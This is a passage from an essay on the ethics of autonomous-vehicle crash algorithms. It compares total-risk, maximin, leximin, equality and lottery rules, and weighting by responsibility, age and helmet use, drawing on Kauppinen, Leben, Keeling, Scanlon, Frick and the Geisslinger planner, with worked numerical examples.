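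The argument becomes weaker as the cars become safer. Based on Waymo's record, a five-mile trip has about a one in 8 million chance of an injury crash with a pedestrian. Kauppinen's conditions require a risk that isn't negligible, and he excuses sunbathers because their risk is negligible. A rider who would otherwise have driven herself has even made the streets safer. Kauppinen's conditions also excuse a patient with no other way to reach a hospital, and presumably a child whose parents put her in the car, but the planner has no information about why people are travelling. Still, the occupant benefits from the trip and the pedestrian usually doesn't, which is a reason to settle near-ties in the pedestrian's favour.

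### Can a car judge responsibility?

Kauppinen points out that people judge responsibility all the time. We honk at a cyclist who speeds onto the road assuming that we'll give way, but not at one who didn't notice us. He doubts that present or near-future cars can pick up the cues for such judgments in real time. He sees this as a reason to limit self-driving where cars mix with people, perhaps by making human drivers take over there, though he accepts that this would probably increase the total number of accidents.

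Waymo's record shows how large that rise could be. If humans had driven the same miles, there would have been about 86 more injury crashes with pedestrians, and the driver would have had a choice about whom to hit in only a few of them. Handing over control during an emergency wouldn't work either. Lin cites simulator experiments in which people who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the traffic, while a typical accident allows one or two seconds.

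Human drivers are also less reliable judges than the argument assumes. In Kauppinen's case, the truck driver infers what is happening from the students' appearance and the time of year. A driver who judges strangers by their appearance in half a second can easily mistake her prejudice for insight.

### People who were never involved

The distinction Hübner and White draw in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* requires less knowledge about people's motives. They criticise an argument for harm minimisation by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who imagine self-interested people agreeing on a rule for crashes without knowing their own position in one. Gogoll and Müller argue that these people would choose the rule under which the fewest people get hurt, because it gives each of them the best odds.

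Hübner and White reply that the same reasoning supports philosopher John Harris's imagined "survival lottery". Whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill her to save them. Everybody's odds of survival improve, yet most people find the scheme appalling. If we consider only the odds, we overlook that the healthy person had no part in the patients' trouble. A customer in a roadside café has no part in a crash either, so a car shouldn't plough into her even if that would save more people.

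Hübner and White would minimise harm only among the people involved, but they leave open which of two definitions of "involved" is better. The first draws on Philippa Foot's distinction between harming people and failing to help them. It counts people as involved if the car would hit them unless it did something, and gives everyone else a right to be left alone by the car. The second draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson, who compared workmen on a railway track, warned of the danger and paid extra for it, with a picnicker whom the mayor had assured that the place was safe. The picnicker has the stronger claim to protection. This definition counts people who have entered traffic as involved, but not people on the pavement or in a café.

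The difference matters in the three-manoeuvre example if the oncoming car has only a driver in it. B then scores 11 and C scores 12. Thomson's reading allows B because the oncoming driver has entered traffic, but Foot's rules it out because the driver was safe until the self-driving car moved towards him. Foot's reading is hard to apply to a planner, which compares hundreds of trajectories several times a second, because none of them counts as doing nothing. Even keeping straight on is a choice. Thomson's reading is easier to apply because the car can usually detect who is on the road with a map and a camera.

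Neither version should be an absolute ban on adding to an uninvolved person's risk. Such a ban would stop a car from mounting an apparently empty pavement to save a child, because somebody might be standing in a doorway. Giving more weight to people off the road is more sensible. Suppose manoeuvre C puts a risk of 0.5 on someone walking behind the hedge. If her weight is 1, C scores 12.5 and beats A, which scores 14. C does worse than A only if her weight is above 4.

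### Four people in the way

Three cases test both views. In each, the car can avoid a person in the road ahead by swerving onto the pavement, where someone is riding a bicycle. The person in the road is an adult jaywalker in the first case, a small child in the second and someone fleeing an attacker in the third.

| | Responsible for the danger? | In the car's path? | Has entered traffic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
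| Jaywalker who doesn't look | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child who runs out | No | Yes | Yes, but too young to understand the risk |
| Person fleeing an attacker | No | Yes | Yes, but not by choice |
| Cyclist on the pavement | No | No | No |

Both views protect the cyclist from a swerve that would save the jaywalker. They differ if the car could save the jaywalker by driving its occupant into a ditch. Kauppinen's principle favours the occupant, since the jaywalker is more responsible than someone who merely took a ride. Hübner and White would minimise harm, because both people have entered traffic.

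The child isn't responsible, because she couldn't foresee the danger, and neither is the person fleeing, because staying put would have been too great a sacrifice. If two children run out, Kauppinen's view implies that the car should steer towards the lone cyclist, as in the case of the marathon runners. Hübner and White's rule against swerving onto pavements would forbid this. Their rule seems better for a fleet, even though it allows the worse outcome here. People on a pavement rely on cars staying off it, and the car may not have detected everyone there. Hübner and White add that human drivers can more easily predict a car that follows fixed constraints, which is also a reason against Kauppinen's lottery.

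The cyclist may be breaking the law by riding on the pavement, but that did not help cause the emergency. A planner that gave less weight to harming any rule-breaker would therefore penalise the cyclist for an irrelevant offence.

### Is a discount a punishment?

Kauppinen denies that the students deserve to be hurt, since they are "just kids having fun". He claims only that if the truck must hit someone, the students have less ground for complaint than Sven. This differs from punishment, which a court imposes even when nobody else would otherwise suffer the harm.

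But the difference disappears if the planner applies the discount to every term of its cost function. On the figures used earlier, a one-in-a-million risk of death counts the same as 42 minutes of travel time. With a 50 percent discount, the same risk to a jaywalker would count as 21 minutes, so the car would pass her faster or closer to save time. Kauppinen's argument doesn't justify this, because it concerns risk that somebody has to bear. The discount should therefore apply only when the planner compares risks to different people, not when it compares risk with delay or comfort.

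A court also hears the defendant before it decides, which a car cannot do. On camera, someone fleeing an attacker looks much like a careless jaywalker, and a deaf pedestrian who hasn't heard the car may look careless too. The planner could multiply the discount by the probability that the person is responsible, but this treats innocent people badly. Suppose it estimates a 40 percent chance that the cyclist in the three-manoeuvre example swerved carelessly, and the full discount is 50 percent. It then discounts her risk by 20 percent, which is enough to change the choice from C to A, so she bears the danger even though she is more likely innocent than not.

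Requiring near-certainty would avoid this result, but then the discount would almost never apply. The company that writes the test also has an interest in finding other people responsible. Jang's crash study found signs of this bias in the operators' written reports.

Kauppinen mentions a possible defence based on incentives, since people might take more care if carelessness cost them protection. The effect would probably be small. Someone who steps in front of a moving car despite the danger of dying is unlikely to be deterred by a slightly lower weight in its software. Extra protection for people off the road is a better way to act on the same concern for innocent people, because it doesn't require the car to judge anybody's motives. (Some planners do encode responsibility, as a later section describes.)

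### Does a child's life count for more?

Lin imagines a car that must swerve left into an eight-year-old girl or right into an 80-year-old grandmother. If it keeps going straight, it will kill both. Many people would save the girl, who has her whole life ahead of her, and the grandmother might well agree.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) compares what different moral theories imply about choosing between a younger and an older person. A utilitarian would favour the young, because they have more well-being to come. A contractualist would ask what we would choose if we didn't know which of the two we were, and would plausibly also favour the young. A Kantian would refuse to treat one life as worth less than another. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took that position and ruled out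 any distinction by age.

Weighting by age also differs from weighting by sex or race because nearly everyone who is old has been young, so a rule that favours the young could treat people alike over their whole lives. But people who are already old when the rule comes in would be disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited from it.

Lin objects that a reason to discriminate may still be illegitimate. The professional code of the IEEE, an engineers' association, commits its members to treating people fairly regardless of age. Age is relevant when a director casts a child's part in a film, but Lin doesn't think that a difference in life experience makes it relevant here. He is also uneasy about choosing at random, since that would ignore any reasons for favoring one person over another.

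Saving more years of life looks much less attractive once we put numbers on it. If the girl has 72 years left and the grandmother nine, this rule tells us that the car should kill seven women of 80 rather than the girl. Weighting people by their remaining years would also affect ordinary driving. In the lane example, the car moves 30 centimetres away from the cyclist only if her weight is above 0.8. Suppose a cyclist with 40 years left has a weight of 1, and other people's weights are proportional to the years they have left. Cyclists with fewer than 32 years left, roughly everyone over 50, would then lose the extra room on every pass, unless the planner also allowed for their greater frailty.

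Someone who would save the girl in Lin's case can consistently reject this. A forced choice between one child and one old person is extremely rare, but a fleet passes older cyclists all day. If its cars gave less weight to harm to older people, they would leave those cyclists less room each time. That is a good reason to leave age out of the weights altogether.

### Sex, status and health

Sex is the easiest of these characteristics to exclude. Neither utilitarianism nor contractualism supports giving men and women different weights. Savulescu and colleagues note that someone who didn't know her own sex would want each sex to have an equal chance.

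The one serious argument for counting social status is that saving a surgeon may also save her future patients. But a car can't detect what people contribute to others. It would have to go by signs such as clothes, which mostly indicate wealth. Participants in the Moral Machine, a large online survey, tended to spare people of high status. Savulescu and colleagues reply that widespread preferences can be prejudices, as when almost everyone once believed that women should be subordinate.

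Counting quality-adjusted life-years puts disabled people at a disadvantage because it assumes that disability makes life much worse. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that disabled people often report high life satisfaction, and that other people, even doctors, tend to misjudge what living with a disability would be like for them. Even a planner designed to maximise well-being might therefore have no reason to protect disabled people less.

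### When physics treats people unequally

A planner that weighs harm to everyone equally will still treat people differently, because the same collision doesn't hurt everyone equally. To tell whether a difference comes from the weights, we can imagine two people with the same probability of the same injury. If the planner would still spare one over the other, it gives that person more weight.

| Characteristic | Where it enters | Does it change a person's weight? |
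| --- | --- | --- |
| An old person has fewer years left | Weight | Yes |
| An old person's bones break more easily | Severity | No |
| A child may run out without warning | Probability | No |
| A jaywalker is responsible for the danger | Weight | Yes |
| A cyclist is wearing a helmet | Severity | No |

A car can give a frail person more room because she would be hurt worse, or slow down near a school, and still give everyone equal standing. But equal weights don't make every result fair. In Goodall's example, a car that aims for the motorcyclist with the helmet penalises the rider who took precautions. Lin adds that this may encourage others to ride without helmets.

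The problem is worse in everyday driving. In the lane example, suppose a helmet lowers the severity of a collision for the cyclist from 0.5 to 0.3.

| Per million passes | Without a helmet | With a helmet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of risks, centre of the lane | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Sum of risks, 30 cm closer to the truck | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Position the car takes | Closer to the truck | Centre |
| Collisions with the cyclist | 1 | 2 |
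| Cyclist's risk | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The helmet makes a collision 40 percent less harmful to its wearer, but the car hits her twice as often because she wears it. She is therefore in more danger than she would be without it, and the car's occupant benefits from her caution.

Lin notes that some people would rather the car hit the cyclist without a helmet, because he has been reckless. But he isn't responsible for the danger by Kauppinen's test, since riding without a helmet didn't create the emergency. It is better to leave helmets out of the severity model, so that the car gives both cyclists the same room. In the lane example, this raises the total risk around a helmeted cyclist from 0.8 to 0.9. The car should still consider helmets in an emergency where it can choose between killing one cyclist and bruising the other, because preventing a death matters more than treating them equally.

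The planner should take into account the protection that a vehicle body gives, even though owners of safer cars will sometimes bear a little more risk. Lin points out that a planner designed to protect people outside the car would choose to hit a Volvo over a less crashworthy car, which penalises buyers who paid for safety. But a planner that ignored vehicle bodies would treat hitting a cyclist as no worse than hitting a car at the same speed. A vehicle body reduces injury far more than a helmet does, and most cyclists aren't careless for travelling without that protection.

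## How should harms to different people be combined?

A planner that gives everyone equal weight still has to combine their separate risks into one score. So far, the three-manoeuvre example has used the total-risk rule, which adds the risks up. The table also shows the largest risk anyone bears and the sum of the gaps between people's risks across all six pairs.

| | Occupant | Cyclist | Other driver | Other passenger | Sum | Largest | Summed gaps |
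| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: brake in lane | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 38 |
| B: move towards the oncoming lane | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| C: leave the road | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

The total-risk rule selects C. The maximin rule selects the trajectory on which the worst-off person fares best, which is B, even though B has the highest total risk. An equality rule that minimises the gaps between people also selects B.

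### The argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding. Imagine choosing a rule for a community of $N$ people without knowing which of them you will be, and with the same chance of being each. As *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* sets it out, your expected utility is

$$EU=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\,U_i$$

where $U_i$ is how well person $i$ fares. This equals the average utility of the community, so a self-interested person would choose the rule with the highest average. In the three-manoeuvre example, someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people would face an average risk of 3.5 under A, 3.75 under B and 3 under C. She would choose C, as the total-risk rule does.

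Harsanyi treated the equal chances as a moral condition that stops people from favouring themselves. Gogoll and Müller, whose argument for minimising harm was discussed in the previous section, treat them as a fact, because nobody can know what position they will be in during a future accident.

People do know something about their future positions, however. Someone who never rides in a car will never be its occupant. If she cycles everywhere, and is the cyclist in all of these encounters, her risk is 12 under A, 1 under B and 0 under C. Compare a commuter who is the occupant in 70 percent of her encounters and takes each of the other positions in 10 percent. Her average risk is 2.6 under A, 5.1 under B and 8.4 under C, so she should choose A. In general, a self-interested person wants to minimise

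$$\sum_i q_i R_i$$

where $q_i$ is her own chance of being in position $i$. These chances work exactly like weights in a cost function. If most voters were commuters, self-interest would therefore lead them to an occupant weight well above 1.

We could return to Harsanyi's version and ask the commuter to imagine having an equal chance of being each person affected, because travelling by bicycle doesn't make the cyclist less deserving of protection. But the argument would then rest on fairness rather than the commuter's own interest. Someone could accept that fairness requires us to choose as if we didn't know our own position, and still doubt that it requires adding up harms to different people.

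### Leben's algorithm

The philosopher John Rawls had this doubt. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides who they are. Unlike Harsanyi's choosers, they have no probabilities, so they don't assume an equal chance of being each person. Rawls argued that they would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible.

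*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) turned this idea into a procedure for cars. The software lists the people affected and the actions open to it, then estimates each person's probability of surviving each action. It finds the lowest probability for each action and takes the action where that figure is highest. If several actions tie, it ignores the tied figures and compares the next-lowest ones. If nothing is left to compare, it chooses at random.

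Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. The car can either brake, but still hit the pedestrians, or swerve into a wall.

| | Passenger survives | Each pedestrian survives | Lowest figure | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
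| Brake | 99% | 5% | 5% | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 1% | 99% | 1% | 1.03 |

Leben's algorithm brakes, because each pedestrian's 5 percent chance of surviving the impact is better than the passenger's 1 percent chance of surviving the wall. Braking adds almost three expected deaths compared with swerving. If we swap the two percentages, the algorithm swerves. So a difference of four percentage points decides whether the car hits four people, and no car can estimate survival that precisely.

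According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben has two replies to the complaint that this is counterintuitive. The first is that we might find braking more acceptable if we didn't know which of the five people we would be. But someone with an equal chance of being each of them has a 76 percent chance of dying if the car brakes and a 21 percent chance if it swerves, so not knowing who we would be doesn't by itself make braking attractive. The second is that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if followed consistently. This is probably true, but the same reply could be used to defend almost any rule.

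### How to break ties

How a maximin rule handles ties matters because it can consider the number of people harmed only when the worst outcomes are tied. Suppose five people will certainly die under one action and one person under the other. The worst outcome is the same in both, so the 2017 algorithm ignores every death, finds the remaining people equally safe, and chooses at random.

*Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) abandons this rule because ignoring all the tied figures can miss an improvement that leaves nobody worse off. If three people would fare 1, 2 and 2 under one action and 1, 1 and 2 under another, the earlier rule ranks the actions equally, although the first is better for one person and worse for no one. Leben's new rule, leximin, removes only one tied figure from each action before comparing again. It therefore ranks 1, 2, 2 higher, and it also favors saving the five.

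Leximin can settle the choice between A and C if B isn't available. The largest risk is 12 under both, so the planner removes one 12 from each and compares the next-largest risks. It selects C because that risk is 0 under C and 2 under A.

Leben acknowledges a problem with incentives that this way of breaking ties doesn't solve. Maximin protects whoever is most likely to die, so people can lose protection by being careful. He replies that dilemmas are rare and that precautions still help in every other situation. The lane example suggests otherwise. If the cyclist has no helmet, she faces the largest risk when the car is in the centre of the lane (1.0), so maximin moves the car away from her. If she wears one, the largest risk is 0.6 in both positions, so leximin returns the car to the centre, where the smaller risk is lower (0.2 rather than 0.3). She therefore loses the extra room by wearing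 a helmet, as she did under the total-risk rule in the last section.

### Keeling's objections

Keeling (2017) argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that we should reject Leben's answer, partly because a car's choice is unlike the one Rawls described. Rawls's principles distribute primary goods, which people want whatever else they want, such as liberty and income. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is one. Under Leben's algorithm, people therefore have to choose between gambles on a good, which is a different problem from dividing the good itself.

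Rawls also recommended maximin only when the people choosing have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about what they could gain above a guaranteed minimum, and face other options with outcomes they could hardly accept. The last condition fits a fatal crash, but the first two don't. A planner estimates probabilities all the time, and anyone would care about the difference between a 5 percent and a 99 percent chance of survival.

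Keeling's argument also uses the Archimedean property, a standard assumption about rational choice. If someone prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, then for some small enough probability $\varepsilon$ she prefers a gamble that gives her $C$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $A$ otherwise to getting $B$ for certain. Most of us accept gambles like this whenever we cross a road to buy something. Maximin rules out these gambles because it ranks them only by $C$, however unlikely $C$ is.

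In an invented example, a self-driving bus carries 50 passengers and a pedestrian is in its path. One manoeuvre gives the pedestrian a 90 percent chance of survival and each passenger a 99 percent chance. The other gives all 51 people a 90.1 percent chance. Under maximin, the bus should make the second manoeuvre because it improves the pedestrian's chance by a tenth of a percentage point, even though expected deaths rise from 0.6 to about 5. Someone who might be any of the 51 people would be foolish to agree to the second manoeuvre.

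Leben could answer that she isn't entitled to assume equal chances. But he assumes them himself to justify his tie-breaking procedure, which he says suits someone who has an equal chance of being the next-worst-off person as well. He adds that this differs from Harsanyi's calculation, because leximin never lets benefits to many people outweigh a greater loss to one. He is right about the difference, but it seems odd to rely on equal chances only to break ties.

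Keeling also points out that leximin saves the greater number when it is certain who will live and who will die. In the case of the four pedestrians, leximin requires the car to brake based on the available estimates. But if each person's survival is independent of the others', there is a more than 99 percent chance that braking would kill more people than swerving, so leximin would almost certainly have required the car to swerve if the outcome had been known.

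These are serious objections to maximin as a complete rule, but the worst-placed person may still have a special claim. In the three-manoeuvre example, choosing B over C raises the total risk by a quarter and halves the largest individual risk. Someone could reasonably accept that trade-off and still reject the one in the bus example. A planner could accommodate both judgments by giving large individual risks extra weight but not absolute priority.

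### Equality for its own sake

Equality is harder to defend as a complete rule. Suppose the car in the three-manoeuvre example had a fourth option, D, that put a risk of 6 on each of the four people. The summed gaps would be zero, so the equality rule would select D over B, even though D is worse for the cyclist and both people in the oncoming car and no better for the occupant. Leximin avoids this mistake because it compares the next-largest risks when the largest are tied at 6.

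Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It doesn't affect Berkey's proposal, which puts reducing total harm ahead of equality. It also doesn't rule out treating equality as one consideration among several, as Geisslinger and colleagues do in a planner that combines five ethical principles.

The period over which we measure the gaps also matters. A planner that equalises risk in each encounter can still leave cyclists in much more danger than occupants over a year, because cyclists face more risk on the rest of the road. Equalising their annual risks might require the car to put nearly all of the risk in an encounter on its occupant. The table only measures gaps over a few seconds, but the complaint that cyclists bear an unfair share of risk is usually about their risk over a year.

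### Can bruises outweigh a death?

The total-risk rule also gives troubling results when many small harms add up. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving bus with 40 standing passengers. Hard braking will save her but throw the passengers against the seats and bruise them all. Gentle braking will spare the passengers but kill her. On the US Department of Transportation's scale, the bruises add up to 0.12 of a death, so under the rule the bus should brake hard. But on a long tram with 400 passengers, the bruises add up to 1.2 deaths, so under the same rule the tram should brake gently and kill the pedestrian.

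John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that harms to different people add up. No passenger on the tram suffers all 400 bruises, so gentle braking doesn't spare anyone a harm worse than death. Taurek applied the same reasoning to deaths. If one person needs a whole dose of a drug to survive and five others need a fifth of it each, he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. Few people accept this conclusion, and surveys about self-driving cars find wide support for saving the greater number.

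T. M. Scanlon (1998), in *What We Owe to Each Other*, also compares people one at a time but sometimes lets numbers count. In his example, a technician called Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. The station can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon holds that it must rescue Jones however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as his. When the harms are equally serious, though, Scanlon lets the larger number decide. Otherwise an extra person whose life was at stake would make no difference to the decision, and she could complain that her life had been left out. Leben cites this argument in support of leximin.

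On this view the tram must brake hard, which seems right. But comparing people one at a time also means that the tram should brake hard to save one pedestrian even if doing so would paralyse all 400 passengers, because each passenger's paralysis is less bad than the pedestrian's death.

Alex Voorhoeve (2014), in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?*, proposes a middle position, often called limited aggregation. Each person has a claim to be spared a harm, which is stronger the more she stands to lose and the worse off the harm would leave her. We discard any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim it competes with, then add up the rest. On Voorhoeve's test, a harm is serious enough to compete with a death if someone could permissibly spare herself that harm instead of saving a stranger's life. She couldn't let a stranger die to avoid a bruise, so bruises are discarded,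 but she might be permitted to do so to avoid paralysis, which therefore counts.

The table applies the three views to the bus with 40 passengers, assuming hard braking gives each of them an injury of the level shown. The second column uses the department's fractions.

| Injury to each passenger | Sum, in deaths | Total-risk rule | Scanlon | Limited aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 0.12 | Brake hard | Brake hard | Brake hard |
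| Moderate | 1.9 | Brake gently | Brake hard | Probably brake hard |
| Serious | 4.2 | Brake gently | Brake hard | Depends on where the line is |
| Critical | 23.7 | Brake gently | Brake hard | Brake gently |

Limited aggregation fits most people's judgments best in this table, but it is hard to build into a planner. Someone has to set the severity at which injuries begin to count against a death, and a slight change in severity across that threshold changes the weight of 40 injuries from nothing to that of several deaths. The ranking of two trajectories can also depend on which others are available, because a claim strong enough to count against a broken wrist may be too weak once another option would kill someone. A planner that generates 210 candidates, many of them terrible, would have to remove the terrible ones before determining which claims were relevant.

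### Before or after the dice are thrown

The examples so far assume that the pedestrian's death is certain. In ordinary traffic, the bus might have only a one in 10 million chance of killing her if it brakes gently. Should we compare the passengers' bruises with her death or with her tiny risk of dying?

If we judge people's prospects beforehand, a bruise that is certain to happen counts as 0.003 of a death and the pedestrian's risk as 0.0000001. Each passenger's claim is then 30,000 times as strong as the pedestrian's, so the bus should brake gently. If we judge the harm that results, we have to consider all the buses in this position. Over 100 million such encounters, gentle braking will kill about ten pedestrians, while hard braking will cause four billion bruises. On both Scanlon's view and limited aggregation, no number of bruises outweighs a death, so the bus would have to brake hard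 every time, and nobody would ride on it.

Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends judging a choice by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. About 1,000 children will die if we choose the second vaccine, and each death is worse than a paralysed leg. Still, Frick thinks we may choose it, because it gives every child a better prospect and we could justify it to each of them in advance. We couldn't do so if we already knew which 1,000 children the vaccine would fail, since it would offer them nothing.

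This view needs a limit, because the survival lottery from the last section also improves everybody's prospects in advance. Frick divides a policy into stages and requires that each be justifiable to everyone it affects, given what is known by then. The lottery fails at the stage when the computer has drawn a name and the doctors have to kill that person. The vaccine passes because nobody does anything further to the children who turn out to be unlucky.

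It is unclear which of the two a self-driving car resembles. Suppose four people take the four positions in the three-manoeuvre example equally often. Beforehand, all of them should want the car to choose C, which gives each an average risk of 3. If installing the software is the last act that needs justifying, as with the vaccine, the engineers can justify C to everyone. But if each choice on the road is a new stage, they must justify C to the person in the car this time, who faces a risk of 12 when B would have exposed nobody to more than 6.

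The comparison with the vaccine seems better for ordinary driving. A risk of 12 over 10,000 encounters is small in each encounter, and someone who loses in one will probably gain in the next. The comparison becomes less convincing as the probability of death approaches one, because an occupant who dies cannot benefit from later encounters. This is a reason to use the total-risk rule for small risks and to limit how much risk the car may put on one person.

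Judging prospects beforehand also doesn't justify the total-risk rule to people who always lose by it. If the four people never changed places, C would always put the whole burden on the same occupant, and she could fairly say that her prospects were worse than under A. A planner can't determine from sensor data whether a cyclist also rides in cars. But a regulator could check the annual injury rates of people who mostly cycle, walk or drive, and require changes if one group was consistently put at greater risk to protect the rest.

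### Scharding's lottery

Tobey Scharding (2021), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, considers crashes in which somebody will certainly die and compares four options for the car. It could kill fewer people, protect its passengers, show equal concern for everyone's survival, or recognise everyone's interests. She rejects choosing by numbers alone, because she thinks killing a smaller group merely to spare a larger one disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. She defends the fourth option, which will probably kill fewer people but doesn't choose who dies by numbers alone.

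A lottery weighted by numbers gives each person's interest in surviving the same influence on the result. Each person in danger gets one ticket. The software draws a ticket and takes the action that saves the winner, along with anyone else that action saves. If the car must kill either one person or five, the one has a one in six chance of being saved, and the five have a five in six chance.

| One person or five | The one is saved | The five are saved | Expected deaths | Average chance of dying |
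| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kill fewer people | Never | Always | 1 | 17% |
| Weighted lottery | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 | 1.67 | 28% |
| Coin toss | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 3 | 50% |

The main weakness of the lottery is that one time in six, the car kills five people when it could have killed one. Their families would learn that the software had identified the less deadly option and rejected it because of a random number. Someone who didn't know which of the six people she would be would also be more likely to die under the lottery than if the car always spared the five, so it is hard to see how the lottery serves everyone's interests better in advance.

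The lottery is even less suitable for choices between risks. In the three-manoeuvre example, the car chooses A if the occupant wins and C if the cyclist wins. The two people in the oncoming car are equally safe under both, so if one of them wins, the software has to draw again. The car therefore chooses A half the time and C the other half. It never chooses B, which is nobody's first choice but exposes no one to a large risk. The lottery rules out such compromises because each ticket records only what is best for one person and ignores how much the others stand to lose.

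### Where the rules agree

Leben expects a car following either the total-risk rule or the maximin rule to drive very safely in normal situations, since under both rules it would steer towards free space and stop to avoid a collision. The table supports this for some cases from earlier sections. For Berkey's two cases, it counts only deaths.

| Case | Total-risk rule | Maximin rule | Equality rule |
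| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane position between truck and cyclist | Move towards the truck | Move towards the truck | Move towards the truck |
| Cliffside Road | Hit the wall | Hit the wall | Hit the wall |
| Country Road | Hit the wall | Hit the wall | Hit the wall |
| Three manoeuvres | Leave the road (C) | Move towards the oncoming lane (B) | Move towards the oncoming lane (B) |
| Four pedestrians | Swerve | Brake | Brake |
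| Tram with 400 passengers | Brake gently | Brake hard | Brake hard |

The total-risk and maximin rules disagree when lowering the largest individual risk would raise other people's combined risk by a larger amount. Moving from C to B, for example, takes 6 off the occupant's risk and adds 9 to the risks of the other three people. In the lane example, moving towards the truck takes 0.5 off the cyclist's risk and adds 0.4 to the occupant's, so the rules agree.

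Leben predicts that a utilitarian planner, which adds up the risks, would have fewer collisions in total, while a maximin planner might have fewer fatal ones. The prediction about fatal collisions is doubtful. If the planner measures risk as the chance of death, as he suggests, adding up the risks minimises expected deaths by definition. Maximin could then lead to fewer fatal collisions only if more people died per fatal collision.

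Minimising total risk and maximin should lead to different choices more often where many people are close together. Each additional person a manoeuvre endangers adds to the total risk but may not change the largest individual risk. On an otherwise empty country road with one cyclist ahead, a car will usually do the same thing under either rule. On a city street with a full bus beside it, the car may have to choose between a moderate risk to the cyclist and a slightly smaller risk to each of 40 passengers. Maximin would put the risk on the passengers, even though their combined risk is greater.

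## Can a car be programmed to spread risk fairly, and what did tests show?

A planner can score each trajectory by several of these rules and add up the scores. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues does this. They described it in a preprint in July 2022, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. They agree with an expert group of the European Commission that no single principle can distribute risk acceptably.

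### Four terms in one score

The planner first sorts its trajectories into the four validity levels described earlier, then scores those in the best level available. The penalty for risk in that score has four terms:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_B J_B+w_E J_E+w_M J_M-w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk of the $n$ road users, including the car itself. $J_E$ is the average gap between two road users' risks, and $J_M$ is the worst injury that anyone might suffer, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1:

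$$J_B=\frac1n\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|,\qquad J_M=\bigl(\max_i H_i\bigr)^{\gamma}$$

$J_R$ is a responsibility discount, and the designers set the weights $w$.

The first term ranks trajectories as the total-risk rule does. The third is named after the maximin rule but works differently, because it ignores probability. A one-in-a-million chance of a fatal injury adds as much to $J_M$ as a one-in-ten chance. Probabilities in traffic are usually tiny, so without the exponent $J_M$ would be far larger than the other terms. Geisslinger and colleagues added the exponent to shrink it.

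The table gives scores, in ten-thousandths, for the three-manoeuvre example with equal weights and no discount. The worst possible injury has an assumed severity of 0.6 in manoeuvre A, 0.5 in B and 0.4 in C.

| | A: brake in lane | B: towards the oncoming lane | C: leave the road | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average risk | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | C |
| Average gap | 6.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 | B |
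| Worst injury, exponent 1 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | C |
| Sum with exponent 1 | 6,010 | 5,006 | 4,009 | C |
| Sum with exponent 10 | 70.3 | 16.0 | 10.0 | C |
| Sum with exponent 20 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 9.0 | B |

With an exponent of 1, the worst injury alone determines the planner's choice. With an exponent of 20, the worst injury hardly matters, and the planner moves the car towards the oncoming lane to even out the risks. So equal weights don't give the principles equal influence, and the exponent, which looks like a technical adjustment, determines whether the occupant goes into the ditch.

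Dividing by the number of road users also means that the car may take a larger risk with one person because others happen to be nearby. Suppose that passing a cyclist closely would save a few seconds and endanger only her. If nobody else is around, the average risk is half of hers. If the car also detects 18 people whom the manoeuvre doesn't affect, the average is a twentieth of hers. The average gap also shrinks tenfold, but the value of the time saved stays the same. The maximum acceptable risk limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

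### The responsibility term

The last term subtracts $J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$, where $r_i$ is a road user's responsibility on a scale from 0 to just under 1. A road user gets a higher value for breaking a traffic rule, for being in a heavy vehicle, or for having had the better chance to avoid the collision, as when a driver runs into the car ahead. To detect rule-breaking, the planner works out the area each road user could legally and physically reach in the next few seconds. If a possible collision with a cyclist would happen outside the cyclist's area, the planner treats her as responsible for avoiding it. Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how much each kind of violation should count.

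The formulas in the preprint seem to contain an error. $J_B$ divides by the number of road users and $J_R$ doesn't, so $J_B - J_R$ weights a person's risk by $1/n - r_i$. With four road users and a responsibility of 0.3, the weight is −0.05, and the car would improve this part of its score by putting the person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their weighting prevents this, so they presumably meant to divide both terms by $n$.

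With that correction, the discount has less effect than it had on the total-risk rule, where a discount of one sixth was enough to move the danger back to the cyclist. It now reduces only the average risk, and she still counts in full in the gaps and the worst injury. With an exponent of 20, the planner chooses B however large her discount is.

### A full bus counts once

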